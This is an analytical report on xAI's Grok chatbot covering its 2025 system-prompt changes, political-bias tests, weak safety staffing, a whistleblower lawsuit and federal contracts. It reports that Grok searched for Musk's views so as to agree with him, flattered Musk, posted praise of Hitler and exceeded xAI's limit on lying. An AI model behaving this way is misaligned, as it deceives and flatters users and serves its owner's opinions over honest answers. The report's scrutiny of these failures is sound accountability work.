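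xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts and without a model card. Willison soon asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok displays a summary of its reasoning, and this showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject because his "stance could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". Two other people saw the same kind of search, according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, but a fourth user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements and choose "Palestine". The wording mattered too. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports.

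Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) considered this more revealing than the Hitler posts. xAI gave a more innocent explanation on 15 July, which Willison quotes. When a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for the views of xAI or Musk in order to agree with the company. The mixed results fit this explanation better than they fit a secret order to obey Musk, which should have worked more reliably. The explanation is still hardly reassuring, because it means that Musk's opinions could shape Grok's answers on a war without anyone at xAI having asked for it.

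xAI also admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler" and given that as its name. The failure of one model had reached its successor through the news it made. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and promised to keep monitoring the model. Four months later Grok was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and rivalled Isaac Newton in intelligence. Musk blamed manipulative prompts from users.

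### The New York Times tests

In September 2025, The New York Times tested how far xAI's instructions had moved Grok's politics. Its reporters took 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the interface xAI sells to programmers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that they added the system prompts xAI had used on X at different dates, which let them recreate earlier versions of the chatbot and compare their answers. They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, which reduces the effect of chance.

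With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Musk later complained about an answer Grok gave to that question, and with the prompt of 6 July, Grok blamed the left. The prompt of 11 July, which told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, moved other answers further in the same direction. Three days earlier Grok had said that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but with the new prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff".

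By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could evidently use a prompt to push Grok in a general direction, but not to choose its opinion on every subject.

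The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This supports xAI's claim that instructions alone can change Grok's behaviour, because the prompt was the main difference between the two versions. It also makes the slant on X look like an editorial choice, since xAI wrote and published those prompts itself.

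The tests are limited because their survey questions measure ordinary political leanings, and a chatbot can give conservative answers on tax without praising Hitler. The reporters also asked their questions outside X, without hostile threads for Grok to imitate, so the tests did not recreate the conditions of 8 July.

A later study led by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia compared Grok's judgements on controversial topics with those of other leading models and found them similar, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*. Both findings can be true, because Grok gave progressive answers when it was new and so could move some way to the right and still resemble its competitors, particularly when tested without the prompt used on X.

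### Change control, testing and catastrophe

Change control is the set of rules for who may change a product in use and what checks each change must pass. By xAI's own account, its change control failed three times in five months. In February an employee made a change alone, in May someone bypassed the review, and in July an update restored text that nobody intended to use. The July failure came less than eight weeks after xAI promised stricter controls.

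The measures xAI promised in May only partly suited the problem in July. A reviewer might easily miss an old instruction that returns as a side effect of other code. The revived lines were apparently not in the published prompt, so anyone reading it on GitHub would have seen only some of the instructions Grok was following. Constant monitoring should have helped more. xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July but did not disable the account until after three in the afternoon, so Grok kept posting for more than three hours after staff knew about the problem.

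xAI's description of its testing raises another doubt. The company said that it evaluates each new model, then connects it to the X account and tests the two together, with red-teaming and simulated users of different kinds. Either it did not run such tests on the update of 7 July or they missed behaviour that real users provoked within hours. The first is more likely, since xAI described the procedure mainly as a check on new models. It later simulated the threads that had gone wrong and said that it had added checks before each release.

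That excuse does not apply to Grok 4, a new model that should have gone through the full procedure. "What is your surname?" and "What do you think?" are among the first things a curious person might ask a chatbot. Outsiders found both problems within a week of the launch.

These failures are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Writing a hateful post takes no rare knowledge, and weaker models could do it years ago. The danger of mass casualties depends on whether a model can give expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack, whether its safeguards withhold that help, and whether people can keep control of it. Whether a chatbot is polite or offensive doesn't settle any of these questions. Grok 4's high score on the virology test is more relevant to this danger than anything Grok posted on 8 July. Judging developers by offensive posts would also favour any company whose chatbot talks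 only in private, where journalists can't see its worst answers.

The July failure is indirectly relevant to weapons misuse, because the system prompt was one of Grok 4's two main protections against misuse. According to xAI, a few stray lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. Similar lines might also weaken its refusal to help with a weapon. The other protection, a set of filters, works separately and should survive such a mistake. The failure is therefore a reason to trust the system prompt less as a protection, though no one has shown that it gave anybody dangerous knowledge. Fixing mistakes quickly would also matter more with weapons, because xAI can delete a post but cannot take back a recipe that someone has already copied.

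### Prompts and political favour

If political proximity loosened xAI's practice, the effect should show soonest in Grok's system prompt. The main changes of 2025 ran as follows.

| Date | Change to Grok's instructions | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation; soon removed | In office |
| 14 May | Give a set response on a political topic; removed within hours | In office |
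| 4–6 July | Assume media bias; don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Public quarrel with Trump |
| 7–8 July | Obsolete instructions return; xAI deletes them and the line on politically incorrect claims | Public quarrel |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust mainstream media | Public quarrel |
| 15 July | Politically incorrect claims allowed again | Public quarrel, the day after the Defense Department announced its contract |

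This order fits poorly with the insulation explanation. If political favour had emboldened xAI, the company should have introduced its bold prompts while Musk was in office. But it disowned and reversed both of the changes made in that period. The changes it made openly and defended came in July, when Musk had least reason to expect protection from Trump.

Two details could still support that explanation. First, the revived instructions required Grok to hold to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", a phrase that xAI had added to Grok's prompt in May, so some of the text behind the July posts probably dates from Musk's last weeks in office. Second, xAI restored the line about politically incorrect claims one day after the Defense Department announced its contract, when the company had just learned that it would not lose that customer over the scandal. But xAI had already begun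 to push Grok's answers further to the right on 11 July, before the announcement, so the contract cannot have started that push.

The continuity explanation fits the aim better, because Musk wanted a less progressive Grok whether or not he was on good terms with Trump. He complained about Grok's progressive answers in December 2023, when he had no ally in the White House, and again in June 2025, after he had fallen out with Trump. In March 2026, when Musk was back in favour, an xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*.

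Yet xAI pursued that wish more forcefully in 2025. In 2023 Musk had promised to bring Grok closer to neutrality, but xAI's prompts of July 2025 invited it to offend. The way people used Grok had also changed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, by May 2025, people had spent several months asking Grok to settle arguments in public threads. A bad answer that one subscriber might once have read in private now appeared in public. The larger audience explains why the failures did more harm, but not why xAI restored the line about politically incorrect claims a week after Grok had praised Hitler. The most likely reason is that Musk still wanted Grok to talk that way.

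## What former staff have said

Outsiders can read what Grok wrote and, since May 2025, many of the instructions it was given. They depend on people who worked at xAI for accounts of the arguments inside the company before a release, and most of those who have spoken had already left.

The widest account is a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. The same month, Field (2026) quoted two former employees in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, written for the technology site The Verge. In June, an engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI under his own name.

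Kim has a financial stake because he is seeking damages, though he will have to defend his statements in court. The unnamed sources have no obvious financial stake, but nobody can cross-examine them or check how much they could see. Several asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Some may have talked to more than one reporter, so two matching accounts could come from the same person.

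### A safety team of two to six people

Two people told the Post that for most of 2025 only two or three employees worked on preventing major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon. Similar teams at OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. Kim gave the New York City Council a similar figure in October 2026, saying that three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Herald Corp, a South Korean publisher, citing The Information, reported that the team had about six members in late 2025 and has shrunk since. The figures could all be right if xAI hired a few people after the Hitler posts, or the sources may have counted different jobs.

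A team that small can run standard benchmarks and write up the results, which make up much of xAI's 2025 model cards. It could hardly have tested every change to Grok's prompt as well. Overwork might also explain why xAI was slow to notice the scoring mistake in its refusal tests.

Accounts differ on how the team broke up. According to the Post, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. One of Field's sources said the company had let the safety team go, and he called safety "a dead org at xAI". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk said some departures that winter were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". The organisation chart he published in February showed product areas and no safety team, though people may have gone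 on doing safety work within those areas.

Field's other source went further and said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That can't be literally true, since somebody ran the safety tests in xAI's model cards. Both sources are more credible on how xAI made decisions, which they could see directly. One said that staff settled much of what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the public product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. That account fits the change-control failures of 2025.

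### Sexual content and "user active seconds"

The Post's best-documented finding is that xAI asked the human data team, which trains Grok, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The request came a few weeks before Musk left the government in May 2025. Two former employees confirmed it, and the reporters obtained a copy of the waiver. xAI had at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it, but two people said the company had changed that rule by the summer. A worker on the image generator estimated that it fulfilled about 90 per cent of requests to "undress" someone.

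Other workers have given similar accounts. In Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire*, staff describe reviewing hundreds of explicit images, videos and recordings, and transcribing users' conversations for a programme called Project Rabbit.

After leaving DOGE, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there, according to two of the Post's sources. He promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Within weeks xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. Ani's instructions, which the reporters verified in the website's source code, were to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to demand the user's undivided adoration.

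Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the image tools might produce illegal pictures of children or celebrities. xAI built the tools into X in December anyway, and a wave of sexualised images followed. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's questions.

xAI's push for users worked. Grok had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, but it reached the top ten in January 2026, and its daily downloads were 72 per cent higher than in the same part of December. Two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content. If they are right, xAI would have lost much of its audience by restoring its old limits.

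### Musk's case against a safety department

Musk responded to the February 2026 reports by saying that "everyone's job is safety". He called a separate safety team a "fake department" with no power, meant to calm outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no such team and made the safest car and the safest rocket. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi took this reply and the loss of the team as signs that safety at xAI was in a bad state.

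Musk has a serious argument. Engineers make most of the choices that determine whether a product is dangerous, and they can treat safety as someone else's problem if another department is responsible for it. A department that cannot stop a release may do little except reassure the public. Kim's account supports Musk on this point. xAI had safety staff in 2025, and Kim says his boss ignored their warnings. They were on staff when Grok praised Hitler and when xAI broke its own limit on lying.

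A company can also solve that problem by giving the department power, and Musk's examples don't show that it can do without one. Engineers see when their rocket explodes, and federal agencies license launches and oversee car recalls. But if Grok helped someone make a weapon, xAI's engineers might never find out, and no agency licenses its models. SpaceX has also had trouble with dangers that don't stop a launch. Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer* reports that in 2023 Reuters documented more than 600 injuries to SpaceX workers, including amputations and one death. SpaceX defended its training and protection of staff. The injuries suggest that good engineers can neglect a risk that doesn't affect their product's success, though they aren't evidence about how reliable the rockets are.

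xAI's own experience is a more direct test. Safety staff at X told the Post that they struggled to find out which xAI team they should contact with their concerns. If safety had really been everyone's job, any team would have done.

Musk has since accepted that developers need some outside check. In July 2026 he proposed that competing laboratories review the most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, 2026). His company did not fully adopt his view either. It advertised new safety jobs after the scandal over sexualised images. In October its representative told the New York City Council that her "safety team" could look into an incident (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026).

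### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, two days before SpaceX's stock market listing. He had joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software for training and evaluating Grok. From December 2024 he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder.

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that in December 2024 Kim told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources. It also alleges that Kim warned colleagues in January and July 2025 that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that Ba told him "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, "AI will kill us all anyway". Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that Ba "led research and safety efforts" at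 xAI. If the complaint is accurate, the person leading the company's safety work saw no point in it.

Kim moved to the safety team full-time after the Hitler posts and studied racial and political bias in Grok with Hendrycks. On Friday 12 September 2025 he briefed Musk on the work, and he planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday Ba dismissed him, saying the project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Kim claims that Ba was retaliating and that xAI also wanted to stop his shares from vesting.

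Kim largely avoids blaming Musk. He says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disregarded this. He alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a programming model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. The name and date fit Grok Code Fast 1. If true, the story is rare evidence from an insider that European law affected xAI's testing. But Kim also says that he wrote to Musk on the night of his dismissal to ask for his job back and got no reply. Ba left xAI in February 2026, so blaming him may also make it easier to settle with the company.

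There are reasons to be cautious about Kim's account. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces the cheerful opening lines of his October 2025 farewell post on X, which mention neither a dismissal nor safety. This is weak evidence against him, since people often hide a dismissal from future employers. Hendrycks, Kim's most important witness, isn't neutral, because his Center for AI Safety had named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit. Hendrycks also said publicly in 2025 that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, as TechCrunch reported. Kim's complaint is therefore better read as claiming that xAI tested too little and ignored warnings than that it ran no tests.

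Documents could settle more than either man's memory can. Kim says he sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination in August 2025, and the company should still have it.

xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly to the allegations when Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, described the suit. No court is known to have ruled on them by the end of November 2026.

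xAI came closest to answering Kim's allegations at the New York City Council's hearings on AI. The company did not attend the first, on 5 October, despite a subpoena, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. On 16 October Kim repeated his main allegations and added that xAI had pressed him to bypass safety features. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs, said under oath that she knew nothing of his dismissal or his allegations. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. Menin had an interest too, because she had just introduced a bill to give AI whistleblowers a share of any fines. It would be odd for a government affairs manager not to know of a lawsuit that Bloomberg's *Former xAI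 Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) had covered four months earlier, but her answer neither confirms nor contradicts Kim's allegations.

### Beliefs, competitors and Washington

None of these witnesses said that Musk's standing in Washington influenced a decision about safety. Kim blamed Ba's hurry to build a superintelligence before anyone else. One of Field's sources blamed Musk's beliefs, saying that he wanted Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". Both of Field's sources also said xAI was struggling to catch up with OpenAI. In March 2026, Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

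Former staff's silence about politics is only modest evidence against the insulation explanation. Engineers rarely hear what an owner expects from regulators, and mentioning Trump would not help Kim's claims under California employment law. Still, safety staff at X told managers that the image tools might break the law. If managers had replied that nobody would prosecute, someone would probably have told the Post.

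Kim's account of the resources xAI gave to safety favours the continuity explanation. He says they were already too small in December 2024 and that Ba was dismissing the whole subject that autumn, before Musk held any office. The new rules on sexual material are harder to reconcile with continuity, because they were a real loosening in 2025. The waiver dates from Musk's last weeks in government, as the insulation explanation would predict. But xAI kept loosening its limits through the summer, when, under that explanation, his quarrel with Trump should have made it more careful.

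Musk's presence explains this sequence better. He had less time for xAI while he was at DOGE, and he pressed for more users when he came back. His government job may have held the company back for a few months. The dates are too vague to be sure, because the Post puts his return in early spring in one passage and after he left DOGE in another. If he was back by early spring, he may have been responsible for the waiver.

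Kim described Musk as insisting on lawful testing, while Field's source described him as wanting fewer restraints. Both descriptions could be accurate. In January 2026 Musk said Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. An owner who thinks that way may pay for the tests the law requires and allow whatever it does not forbid. xAI's safety practice would then depend heavily on which laws exist and whether anyone enforces them, and political protection could matter even if nobody at the company spoke of it.

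## The federal government as a customer

A large customer can refuse to buy until a company runs safety tests that no law requires. The Defense Department did something close to this with xAI under President Biden. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which introduces AI across the armed forces, declined to pursue any use of Grok, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Grok's weak safeguards and hard-to-trace training data worried the office, and that xAI had done too little red-teaming.

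In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers much of the government's intelligence, conducted a classified review of several language models. It found security problems in Grok that it did not find in others, including Anthropic's Claude, and some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result. The Journal's sources were anonymous and spoke more than a year later, and the review is still secret. Even so, their account fills a gap in xAI's public record. If they are right, government buyers already thought in 2024 that xAI tested too little, which supports the continuity explanation for xAI's testing as well as its publication.

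Eight months after the NSA's review, CDAO gave xAI a contract.

### DOGE and an unapproved chatbot

Grok was in use in the federal government before any agency is known to have bought it. Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (23 May 2025) reported that Musk's DOGE team was expanding its use of Grok to analyse government data, citing three people familiar with the matter. One of them said the team used a customised version, according to InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*.

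DOGE staff also told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok although the department had not approved it, according to *Reported*, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the same story. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any tool. That month the department shut off all commercial AI tools because it suspected some staff of using them improperly with sensitive data.

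The Office of Congressman Don Beyer published a letter to the administration about another tool, an "AI assistant" for DOGE staff that ran on Grok-2. A DOGE employee who also worked for SpaceX had reportedly built it and hosted it on a personal website.

Political proximity was most direct here, since Musk's own team was spreading his product through the government while he held office. There is no sign that an agency paid xAI for it. The gain would have been familiarity and perhaps access to data that competitors could not see. Conflict-of-interest law applied to Musk, so it matters whether he took part, and nobody has established that he did. DOGE reportedly skipped an agency's approval of new software, and a company whose product gets in without that approval has less reason to prepare for it.

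### An equal share of the Pentagon's money

xAI's first known federal contract came on 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler on X. CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described them as two-year prototype contracts, so xAI could expect at most $100 million a year on average, and possibly much less.

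CDAO made the awards under its own purchasing authority and presented their speed as an achievement. It did not mention a safety review of any of the four companies. Two months later, the Pentagon still had not posted any public contracting records for the awards, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

The equal contract ceilings are evidence against special favour. So is the timing, because at that point Musk's quarrel with Trump still seemed to put his companies' existing contracts at risk, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

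xAI's entry into the group is more suspicious. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 10 September. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), published by her office, cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, an article on her website, adds that the Pentagon had reportedly not considered xAI for such contracts before March 2025.

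If that is correct, the Pentagon took up xAI's case in March, while Musk was running DOGE, and finished it while he was quarrelling with Trump. The date of the award would then be weak evidence for or against favouritism, because the decisive step came earlier. The March timing also has an ordinary explanation, since xAI had released Grok 3 in February and a buyer that wanted the best American models had a reason to look at the company again.

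Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". She asked for answers by 24 September. When DefenseScoop asked whether Hegseth would reply, a spokesperson said only that the department answers members of Congress directly. Neither Warren nor the department appears to have published an answer.

Experts told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently cut the office that tests new equipment, and that it was unclear whether CDAO still had any staff working on responsible AI. That would have reduced scrutiny of all four suppliers, though the company with the weakest safeguards benefited most.

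### How Grok lost its place at GSA and got it back

Civilian agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which keeps a schedule of products with prices agreed in advance. In July xAI announced Grok for Government and said it was on the schedule. In early August GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but not Grok. The federal technology news site FedScoop reported that GSA was still reviewing Grok and that Grok had disappeared from the listings of Carahsoft, which resells software to the government. GSA said it was considering all companies. FedScoop also cited Wired's reporting that GSA had dropped a planned agreement with xAI after the Hitler posts.

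The exclusion lasted only a few weeks. Wired obtained emails in which Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told his staff, "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". According to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, which reproduces the message, Gruenbaum wanted all the earlier products restored, apparently meaning Grok 3 and Grok 4, and asked someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Carahsoft's contract changed within days, and by the end of August agencies could buy both models on GSA's online marketplace.

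Gruenbaum gave the order and attributed it to the White House. Nobody has identified the official who instructed him or the reason. Musk was giving up his plan for a new political party around that time, and the White House may have wanted to encourage him. It may also have wanted every large American developer on the list, since in July Trump had published a plan to spread AI through the government.

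Of all the federal purchases, this one fits the insulation explanation best, because GSA had left xAI out and the White House had that reversed. But the evidence for the White House's instruction is three words in an email that reached the public through the press, although the speed of the change suggests that staff took them seriously. GSA may also have left xAI out partly because of Musk's quarrel with Trump, which, like the Hitler posts, preceded the delay. In that case the White House was ending a political punishment, and the posts may have hurt xAI less than they seemed to.

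xAI published its Risk Management Framework and the overdue Grok 4 model card on 20 August, at about the time of Gruenbaum's email. A company that wanted to get through GSA's review had a good reason to produce such documents. Nothing published connects the two events, but the possibility cuts against a purely European explanation of xAI's sudden openness that month.

### Forty-two cents

On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement under which agencies could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027, with help from xAI engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their models for $1. None of these prices covers the cost of the service. The companies hoped to sell fuller versions later, and xAI's agreement included an upgrade to subscriptions that meet federal security standards.

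GSA said that xAI's models were the last frontier models to join its range, and that they had the lowest price and the longest term, 18 months. The late entry and low price give little sign that xAI was favoured, though it had apparently needed help from the White House to be allowed to sell at all. Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" in GSA's announcement.

When GSA announced the agreement, Grok 4 Fast had been out for six days and had exceeded xAI's own limit on lying. GSA did not mention safety tests in the announcement. Five months later, Gruenbaum said the agency had put xAI through "a comprehensive internal review process", but it has not published the results.

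Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* notes that some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning advocacy groups had criticised the plans to use Grok. The groups based their legal argument on Executive Order 14319 against "woke AI", which Trump had signed in July 2025 and which seeks to keep ideologically biased models out of the government. In August they wrote to Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that a chatbot that had praised Hitler could not satisfy the order. Public Citizen (2025), which helped organise the campaign, sent a second letter on 29 October, after the 42-cent agreement. According to FedScoop, the signatories claimed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had confirmed that the order was meant to prevent exactly this kind of behaviour.

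The argument is strong on the order's purpose but weaker on the product. Agencies presumably get something closer to Grok's business version, which The New York Times found in its tests to be much more neutral than the Grok account on X. Agencies would still need to test it, because the July posts came from instructions xAI had not meant to use.

More than 30 groups signed a third letter in February 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. No official reply to any of the three letters is publicly known. The administration's silence could reflect favour toward xAI, but governments often ignore letters from their opponents.

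### Warnings inside two agencies

By early 2026, some of the most serious criticism was coming from Trump's own administration. A GSA team that studies AI told the agency's leaders in a report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 February. In other words, Grok complied too readily with requests when nobody had added further protections. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model uses.

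Edward Forst, the head of GSA, passed on a warning that reached the White House, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, called a senior xAI executive. This part of the Journal's account is taken here from a summary in *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, published by The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine. It is unknown what Wiles asked for or whether xAI promised anything. The magazine adds that federal agencies were using Grok less and less, except in war games, where officials had found it good at playing an enemy.

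GSA treated Grok inconsistently. Staff were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, a website where federal employees can try different models, but the agency kept Grok off the site, largely because of safety concerns. The site offered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, so OpenAI's were missing too. Meanwhile, Gruenbaum defended the decision to keep Grok on the purchasing schedule.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had a team that wrote memos about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. He left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. In public he only praised his staff. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to using Grok.

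These officials were evidently not too afraid of Musk to put their concerns in writing, which counts against the first premise of the insulation explanation. But their warnings had little visible effect on his contracts, which fits the American pattern of connected firms facing scrutiny without much punishment. The NSA's warning should also carry less weight because xAI had replaced the models of November 2024 several times before the Pentagon let Grok into its most secret systems. The GSA report is recent enough to avoid this problem.

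### Classified networks and the terms Anthropic refused

Hegseth announced on 12 January 2026 that Grok would enter the military's networks, including classified ones. xAI signed the agreement for classified systems in February, and a defence official confirmed it to Axios on 23 February (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Before the agreement, Claude was the only model in the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations. The price of the agreement is not known.

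By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, which had little to do with how well Anthropic or xAI tested its models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon demanded the right to use any model it bought for all lawful purposes, and xAI accepted that wording. According to The Wall Street Journal, the military's use of Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, had worsened the dispute with Anthropic.

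Each side in that dispute had a reasonable argument. An elected government can object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out. But Anthropic was asking for limits where it thought the law was too weak. Surveillance law is older than language models, and a practice can be lawful mainly because Congress never imagined it would be cheap.

Trump responded within days of xAI's agreement by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA publicly supported the order, and Forst spoke of the need for "alignment" and "trust" with industry partners. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join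 Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

xAI's gain is easier to explain by the terms it accepted than by Musk's closeness to Trump. A buyer that is threatening its only supplier needs a replacement quickly, and xAI had no conditions to negotiate. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, had approval only for unclassified work in late February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company was looking for a classified arrangement that would preserve the same safeguards Anthropic wanted.

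Both companies later gained access to the Pentagon's classified networks. *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*, a page on the news aggregator FeedBagel, collects headlines that list seven companies with classified agreements: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the start-up Reflection. The page is a weak source for details. Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government use. If these reports are right, a company could gain access without an owner like Musk, and Anthropic stayed out because it had refused the terms.

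Political closeness may still have affected how much risk the Pentagon accepted. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok equal to Claude across the abilities the military needs. The department took Grok, the weaker model, despite warnings from the NSA and its own responsible-AI staff. It might have done the same for any willing supplier, given how badly it wanted an alternative to Claude. No politically unconnected company that had drawn similar warnings was offering itself as a supplier then, so there is no comparable case.

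In a letter of 15 March, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the evidence that would help to settle this: a copy of the agreement, all communications with Musk about it, and an explanation of how the department had dealt with each concern in the NSA's and GSA's reviews. She also asked whether the Pentagon had formally tested and evaluated Grok, as it does with other purchases. Her deadline of 30 March passed without a published reply.

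Grok was in military use by June 2026, when the Pentagon's AI chief disclosed that it was part of Project Maven, a system that helps analysts interpret intelligence and identify targets. US forces had used Maven in strikes during that year's war with Iran. The disclosure did not establish what Grok had contributed to any strike, or that it had chosen targets. But the AI chief described Grok as one of four AI systems supporting critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, a role well beyond an experiment.

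### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's last and widest deployment was on GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. In February, Parnell promised Grok "in the very near future", but it did not arrive until 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT. The dispute over terms kept Claude out.

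By then, more than 1.7 million people in a workforce of more than 3 million had used the site, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The Pentagon expects them to use Grok for tasks such as market research and managing supplies. Grok is offered under the brand of Starshield, SpaceX's business for government customers, so the merger with SpaceX has given it a supplier the military already knew.

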